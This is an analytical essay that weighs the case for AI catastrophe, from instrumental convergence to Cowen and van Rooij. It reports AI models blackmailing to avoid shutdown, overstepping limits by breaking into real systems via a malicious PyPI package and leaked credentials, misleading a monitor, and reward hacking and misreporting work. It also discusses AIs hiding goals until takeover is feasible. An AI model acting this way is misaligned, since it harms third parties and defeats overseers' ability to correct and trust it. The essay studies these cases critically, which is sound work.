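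Amodei thinks that people who consider the abstract argument for AI risk conclusive have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. One of its most important hidden assumptions is that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal and chooses whatever means serve that goal best. Anthropic's researchers have found that models are much more complicated. Models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the writing they learn from, and later training seems mostly to select among these. Developers can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out every means for itself.

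One reader replied that a system with no tendency to seek power wouldn't be capable enough for the hardest things people want, and that somebody could always build a stronger system that had the tendency. Another reader answered that a programming agent might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing some software, but would still just write the code because training had shaped it to do that. The possibility of somebody building a stronger system is a reason to worry about reckless developers, but it doesn't support the claim that every capable system will seek power.

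Amodei still considers AI dangerous. He denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles", but he thinks it has a real chance of happening. He suggests that a model might learn from science fiction to rebel, or decide that humanity deserves to die for its treatment of animals. It might conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. Some models might have power-hungry personalities, as some people do. Amodei also fears that people will use obedient AI to make biological weapons or to seize power themselves. None of these dangers requires an AI to work out that power would help it achieve some unrelated goal.

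### Waiting until it could win

Defenders mainly reply that their arguments are about systems that could win a conflict with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into the time before such systems exist and the time after. An AI in the first period is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, but one in the second would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only on the weak systems, but the methods have to work on the strong ones the first time.

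If the takeover calculation is right, an AI with little chance of taking over has reason to cooperate, whatever its goals. A trustworthy AI and one waiting for a better chance to take over would therefore behave alike for now, so good behaviour is only weak evidence that a model is trustworthy.

Barnett and colleagues object that there are many steps between a powerless system and an unstoppable one. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will spend some time in a similar position, during which people can find and correct problems. They compare this to genetic engineering, where enhanced humans could, after many generations, easily defeat everyone else, but it would be wrong to say that we get only one try at making the technology safe. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds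 that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a sharp divide between powerless and unstoppable systems. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, thinks that their confidence makes sense only if AI suddenly becomes far more capable, which Yudkowsky denies.

Yudkowsky is right that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. Suppose an AI would try to take over only if its chance of success were above 60%. It would behave well as that chance rose from 10% to 59%, and then attempt a takeover at 61%.

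An AI that hid its goals until it was likely to succeed would have to be patient, judge its chances accurately and never reveal those goals early. Other systems would act with a lower chance of success. Developers also replace their models often, so a model with long-term goals of its own might have to act soon or not at all. Unless it expected its successors to share its goals, it would have reason to act even if it would probably fail. If such models were common, we should expect to see some clumsy attempts fail long before one succeeded.

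### Predictions about today's models

If defenders protect the argument by postponing every test until an AI is able to win, it makes no predictions that can be checked before then. Barnett and colleagues say this has happened. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares predicted neither language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave well, and later maintained that their theory had been compatible with the evidence all along.

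Collier similarly calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". One reason the book gives for expecting alien values is that developers grow AI systems by training them. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write AI by hand. His reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that it is silly to demand experiments when the argument is about future systems. The commenter argued that someone who can think of a deceptive strategy that today's models can't carry out already has a reason to worry about later ones. That is fair if the question is whether deception is possible, but estimating how likely it is requires some knowledge of what training produces.

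Defenders can't treat misbehaviour as evidence for their theory while dismissing good behaviour as no evidence. If good behaviour is equally likely whether or not the theory is true, then so is misbehaviour. But one can be stronger evidence than the other. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of revealing misbehaviour if the theory is true and a 10% chance if it is false. A bad result triples the odds that the theory is true, while a good result multiplies them by only 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. Ten independent good results, though, would multiply the odds by about 0.08.

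The results may not be independent, because a model that recognises one test may recognise them all. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of Anthropic's tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal activity to make it believe nobody was evaluating it. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is remarkably aware of being evaluated and can alter its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. Ordinary conversations are harder to dismiss as tests, but models rarely have anything to gain by misbehaving in them.

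Yudkowsky and Soares do say what they think their theory predicts about current systems. In a supplement to the book that Barnett and colleagues quote, they list six kinds of behaviour that "look just like what the 'alien drives' theory predicts":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed.
- Several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in an invented scenario.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
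- The chatbot Grok praised Hitler's ideas and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT flattered its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide.

They drew up this list after the events, so it is weaker support than a forecast would have been. Barnett and colleagues object that all of this behaviour is human. Collier adds that chatbots' flattery is easy to explain, because it keeps people using the product. Human vices could still be disastrous in a superintelligence, but the list doesn't support the claim that training produces *alien* values.

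Instrumental convergence makes clearer predictions, which researchers can check in current systems. Omohundro's chess robot could use money to pay for tutors long before it could conquer the world, so the predictions also apply to less capable systems. A model that pursues its task flexibly is predicted to seek money, access and ways to keep running whenever these would help and are within reach. A model secretly pursuing a long-term goal is also predicted to gather more than its task requires and hide what it has done.

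### Four break-ins

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026. Four Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to hack a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

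In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, for its fictional target to install. Opening an account required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. To pay for a number, the model tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

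This closely resembles Omohundro's example of a robot that robs banks to pay for chess tutors. The exercise included no instructions about finding money, but the model looked for some, only to get a phone number, and stopped when it no longer needed one. Anthropic found no evidence in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its exercise, worked with other models or tried to conceal its actions. The incident therefore supports the weak claim that agents seek whatever helps with their task, but not the strong claim that they will seek as much power as they can get.

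Anthropic identified two faults, recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept saying it was in a simulation. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, and changed what it saw. With stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that the internet might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as before. It stopped uploading the package only when a message stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

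In another experiment, the researchers reminded the model to interact only with the systems named in its task. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues something because it has already started. That explains the result better than a secret plan does, since there is no obvious reason why a scheming model's behavior would depend on how recent the reminder was.

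The other models also behaved unlike agents determined to succeed by any means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise. The command didn't work, and the model tried seven more times to give up. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company but assumed it had permission. In replays, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. A banner forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero.

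When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words gave weak evidence that it had doubts it didn't express. So the model may not have been honest about its beliefs, although it didn't hide its actions.

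Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, an AI that checks transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A capable model that has convinced itself that nothing is real can therefore escape detection without intending to.

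### Persistence as a simpler explanation

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models break out of their assigned environments more than others. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the task. Anthropic's researchers built a simplified simulation of an attack that an OpenAI system had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the ordinary Claude models they tested repeated the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that they had trained to exploit flaws repeated it in 38% of runs.

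Anthropic also blames a decision about Mythos 5. It had trained one version partly on impossible tasks, rewarding the model for accepting failure, and another version without those tasks. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, which the company now considers a mistake.

These explanations don't require a drive for power. Developers rewarded persistence and sometimes cheating, and the model persisted and cheated where doing so caused real harm. But the explanations support another part of the argument for AI risk, the claim that training can produce tendencies that developers didn't intend and won't notice. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't led it to expect misbehaviour this severe.

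Greater ability didn't make the problem worse in this case. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs. Mythos 5.1, a newer and more capable model, did so in 33%, and only in runs where it wrote that the situation was fake. The situation was fake, so Anthropic is cautious about how much to conclude from these results.

OpenAI had a similar problem the same month. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story published by CNA, describes two main faults. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried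 to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

The abstract arguments would lead one to expect deception and disregard for limits. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to slacken when a task gets hard, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against staying within authorised limits. Developers who reward a model for finishing its work may teach it to carry on without permission and, if they can't always check the work, to report things it hasn't done. Neither report gives rates or describes the tests in detail, so it is hard to say more.

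Both sides can cite the decision to shelve the model as evidence. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safer by finding and correcting faults, and OpenAI did find these faults before release. But the new model was more deceptive than the old one, so developers can't assume that each version will behave better than the last.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which another OpenAI model, still in training and supposed to be offline, exploited a flaw to reach a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for more than two hours. Correcting faults as they appear works only if people can act before the damage is done, and a much more capable system could do a lot in two hours.

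### Blackmail in the laboratory

Experiments that Anthropic reported in 2025 produced the behaviour that best fits instrumental convergence. Researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, although nobody had told them to protect themselves. Self-preservation is the first instrumental goal on Bostrom's list.

Critics say that such experiments all but invite bad behaviour by making blackmail the obvious next step. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers will recognise only afterwards. He is right that this would be dangerous, but if the setup prompted the blackmail, the experiment may not be evidence that the model has a lasting goal that survival serves. A model that blackmails someone because the story seems to call for it is behaving like a character in fiction,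 and it may not try to survive in other situations.

Researchers have since found misbehaviour with even less connection to power. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. A model that coaches a whistleblower may be overstepping its role, but the obvious explanation is that it learned a moral motive from people.

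### Does good training carry over?

The threshold reply would be less worrying if developers could give a model good motives that lasted in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using Claude models that had behaved badly in the blackmail experiments. The obvious method was to train a model on prompts very like those in the test. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, reports that this greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve the model's results on a separate assessment of its behaviour.

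Other methods carried over much better. The researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour on one test fell to about zero, even though the test put the model itself in the dilemma. They also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. This reduced misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, even though the material was unrelated to the test.

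Training on stories and documents very unlike the test still helped, which shouldn't have happened if training could teach a model only to pass particular tests. This is evidence against the most pessimistic view of training. But with the first method, the model improved on the test and not elsewhere, as pessimists would expect. A developer who had looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

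Later evidence from the same company is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some methods carry over and others don't, but it suggests that developers don't yet know how to make the successful methods work reliably.

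Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether good behaviour reveals a model's values. They first trained models on documents discussing the principles each was supposed to follow, then trained them to behave well. Two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the same good behaviour in training can lead to different values. But the researchers influenced which values the models adopted, so the result wasn't random among all the values consistent with that behaviour.

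## Arguments for safety that meet the same objection

People who doubt that AI is very dangerous also rely on general arguments, which defenders of the case for AI risk can test with parallel arguments.

### Nothing has destroyed humanity yet

Grace thinks a superhuman AI is unlikely, on the face of it, to rapidly destroy the world, because nothing else has ever done so. If this were a proof, it would rule out anything happening for the first time. In August 1945, for example, two atomic bombs each destroyed a city, which no single bomb had done before.

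A rule of this kind can work well for years. *Rock is Strong*, a response to an essay by Scott Alexander, retells the story of a security guard at a pillow shop. Whenever the guard hears a noise, it turns out to be the wind, so he concludes that it is never robbers. If robbers come once every decade or two, he may be right for his whole career, but his employer pays him to guard against the rare night when they do come.

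Grace treats the record as a starting point rather than a proof, then looks at two reasons for thinking AI would be an exception and finds both questionable. That is a sensible use of history, and for some dangers the record is very strong evidence. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a 1% chance of destroying it in each century, its chance of lasting this long would have been less than one in ten trillion. (Even this inference needs some care, because only a species that survived can look back at its record.) But the record covers only dangers that were always present, such as asteroids and volcanoes.

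A sceptic might therefore argue from the record of new technologies instead. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander imagines someone pointing out that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone. He answers that more intelligent species of early humans have replaced less intelligent ones about a dozen times, and wiped them out every time.

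The estimated risk depends heavily on which record we choose, as a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. Under this rule, something that has happened s times in n trials has a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of happening next time. That gives 1/102, or about 1%, for inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for successor species. Both records are doubtful guides to AI. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of East Africa for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody knows why most early humans died out. The record of inventions is doubtful because things like printing presses and steam engines don't make plans. Alexander concludes that we need arguments for preferring one record to the other. Even the sceptic's choice leaves a 1% chance of extinction, which nobody would accept from a new kind of power station.

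Some people argue from AI's record so far that future AIs will be safe too. In a passage that a reader quotes on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes them as saying that safety researchers worried about AIs of 10^23 FLOPs (a measure of computation), which turned out to be safe, and then about AIs of 10^24 FLOPs, which were safe too. By that reasoning, a doctor who has doubled a patient's dose several times without harm can safely keep doubling it. A sceptic can answer that doctors often do raise doses in steps, because side effects usually start mildly. This is a good answer if a dangerous AI would also cause minor problems first, but an AI that waited to act until it could win would not.

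### Elephants, gnats and apes

Grace also doubts that greater intelligence reliably brings greater power. Elephants are smarter than gnats, but they don't rule them and have no obvious advantage over them in controlling their surroundings. She cites estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average intelligence. She also notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

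One could reply that people are too similar in ability for the effects to show. Grace answers that differences between people can be large compared with the distance between an ordinary person and no skill at all. In chess, the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 rating points, and rough guesses of the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random range from 400 to 2,800 points.

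The survival of gorillas and chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans decide. Yet several million years ago, this reasoning would have seemed to show that an ape even more intelligent than the others would gain very little. Elephants didn't rule gnats then either, and the cleverest ape in a group probably had little more power than the rest.

Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share what they learn and work together. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob has the discoveries of everyone who lived between them, and he has banks and the internet to help him deal with other people. Similarly, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant John von Neumann worked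 on it.

This is a good disanalogy reply because it explains why humans dominate apes even though clever people don't dominate other people, who share the same culture. But Grace asks her opponents to write any such difference into their argument, and the same rule applies to hers. Her claim then becomes that intelligence brings little power unless whoever has it can also learn from a society and cooperate well. AI systems may be able to do both. Grace's own best guess is that they will easily do better than people at drawing information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating.

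Much of what remains of her argument concerns access. Bob can earn money, own things and vote, but an AI may have no such rights, and its owners may keep whatever it earns. Even a paid AI twice as clever as any human wouldn't get technology twice as good. It could only buy a larger share of the technology everyone else uses. This is a real obstacle for an AI that seeks power slowly and legally, but a smaller one for an AI that takes what it needs, as a Claude model did when it used leaked credentials to enter a company's database.

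The cultural explanation also gives intelligence an important role. Chimpanzees live in groups and learn from each other, but they haven't accumulated knowledge as humans have. Grace allows that some of the small differences between human brains and those of other primates may help with communication. If so, a modest change in the mind greatly increased human power by making culture possible. Nobody knows whether another such change is possible beyond the human level.

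### Going ahead because nobody knows

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radically new technology. When printing began, nobody foresaw the scientific revolution or the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Cowen therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario, including extinction, pretty unlikely. He also suspects that long arguments about AI make people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything could end than how it could hold together. He concludes that we should "take the plunge" with AI.

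Alexander uses the name "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy" for the argument that things will be fine because nobody has any idea what will happen. He gives the example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could say what it would do, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless.

He then considers a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might want to study us, share their technology, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. If we list a hundred such scenarios and only one kills everybody, the chance of extinction seems to be 1%, and adding more scenarios would reduce it further. This is another counting argument, and it fails because nothing makes the scenarios equally likely.

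Alexander's own rule of giving a statement a probability of 50% under complete ignorance also misuses the principle of indifference. But he doesn't apply the rule to AI. After thinking about the question at length, he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%.

Cowen's position is stronger than the one Alexander attacks, which concludes that everything will be fine. Cowen expects a great deal of disruption, supports alignment research and has funded some of it. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land safely, and answers that we can't stay on the ground. He thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change in which his readers grew up is probably ending, so they will face radical uncertainty with or without AI. If they go ahead with AI, they may at least get its benefits, which could include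 help with other threats to humanity. He sees no case for waiting and letting China lead, and no prospect of international cooperation.

The starship example doesn't refute this argument, because nobody would give up large benefits by keeping the starship away. But the argument depends on several forecasts, including that AI will do considerably more good than harm and that countries won't cooperate. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, Cowen can't be confident about its benefits either. He could reply that new technologies have mostly helped people in the past, but then he would have to explain why past inventions are the right comparison for AI.

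People can also predict some things about a technology without knowing how it will change society. A contributor to *Response to Tyler Cowen*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers can tell in advance that a certain nuclear plant design might cause a meltdown. The claim that a misaligned superintelligence would seize power is closer to this kind of prediction than to a forecast about the next century of culture, so it deserves an answer on its merits. But nobody has a theory of what training does to an AI's goals that is as well tested as engineers' theory of reactors, so Cowen can fairly ask for better evidence. According to his blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that is far from certain.

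### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

If nobody could build human-like AI, many worries about it would be premature. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that training a system on data cannot, in practice, produce human-like AI. They focus mainly on how they think AI is distorting the study of the human mind, rather than on safety, but sceptics about AI risk could use their result.

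They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect examples of how people behave in different situations and can use any method of machine learning, including those nobody has invented yet. Ingenia needs only a program that does somewhat better than chance. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might choose any of 10 in a given situation, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so a program that succeeded 2% of the time would be good enough.

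The proof starts from an intractable problem, meaning one whose solution time grows astronomically as the problem gets larger. (Like most such results, this depends on widely believed but unproven assumptions.) Someone has a source of examples, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do appreciably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, we could run it on this source and test the resulting programs on new examples. If one of them clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist. If none did after many attempts, almost certainly no perfect program exists. A fast learning method would therefore solve the intractable problem, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that there is no such method.

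Gyges objects that this reasoning would also rule out phone autocorrect, which certainly works better than chance. Gyges reports that van Rooij and colleagues count about 10^270 possible situations in a fifteen-minute conversation. No program could check them all, but almost all are nonsense that a program never has to consider. Autocorrect also has too many options to check at each keypress, and it works without checking them all.

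The paper by van Rooij and colleagues contains an answer to this objection. They distinguish tasks with a fixed range of problems, such as chess, from human thought, which can draw on anything. A person can play chess, wonder why their opponent left the room angrily, and later use the incident in a novel. They accept that learning may work in very simple situations but deny that it can scale up to human ones. They could therefore say that autocorrect works because its task is so limited. In their view, today's impressive systems are "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously.

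This defence doesn't work against a simpler parallel. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so it would also work for any other source of examples. It would imply that neural networks can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, although they do. It would even imply that a machine can't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint. That rule is easy to learn however large the pictures are, so the problem can't just be one of scale.

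Guerzhoy also identifies the fault in the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues state the problem for examples of human behaviour, but their proof allows examples from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic function. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on such a source. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew.

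To repair the argument, someone would have to show that human behaviour is about as hard to learn as the hardest of these sources. That seems unlikely, since chess players follow the rules and speakers mostly form recognisable sentences. But Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible, and learning human thought could be intractable for some other reason.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that a physical process on Earth has already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is intractable, either they appeared by an extremely unlikely accident or the standard assumptions about which problems are intractable are wrong.

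Even a sound proof would provide little reassurance, because it would apply only to programs that behave like people. A chess program can beat every human without choosing moves as a human would. An AI could likewise be dangerously good at planning or hacking without behaving like a person.

### The same standard for both sides

Gyges finds the same mistake in the proof that human-like AI is impossible and the argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone. Both treat a huge set of possibilities as if developers had to search it blindly. Others in the debate have reason to notice this mistake only in their opponents' arguments. Guerzhoy points out that human behaviour is highly structured, so results about arbitrary sources don't apply to it. Someone who fears AI may welcome this point, but training is highly structured too, so the point also counts against predicting an AI's goals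 from the number of possible goals. A sceptic who rejects that prediction can't then use the number of possible conversations to show that an AI will never learn to hold one.

The same applies to replies that point out a disanalogy. Grace can explain human dominance over apes by culture, and defenders of the risk argument can explain the harmlessness of corporations by the limits on their size and speed. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested on a superhuman AI. Anyone who accepts one and dismisses the other as an excuse should have a reason for treating them differently. A sceptic who counts the harmlessness of corporations as evidence of safety should also count human dominance over apes as evidence of risk.

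Both sides can also argue for a probability instead of certainty, but they need different probabilities. Establishing a 5% chance of extinction makes a strong case for concern, and an argument for safety that leaves that much risk hasn't shown that AI is safe. Under Laplace's rule, a hundred harmless inventions aren't enough evidence for a sceptic to justify an estimate of one in a thousand. Cowen's points about the downsides of delay are relevant to the separate question of what people should do about a 5% chance.
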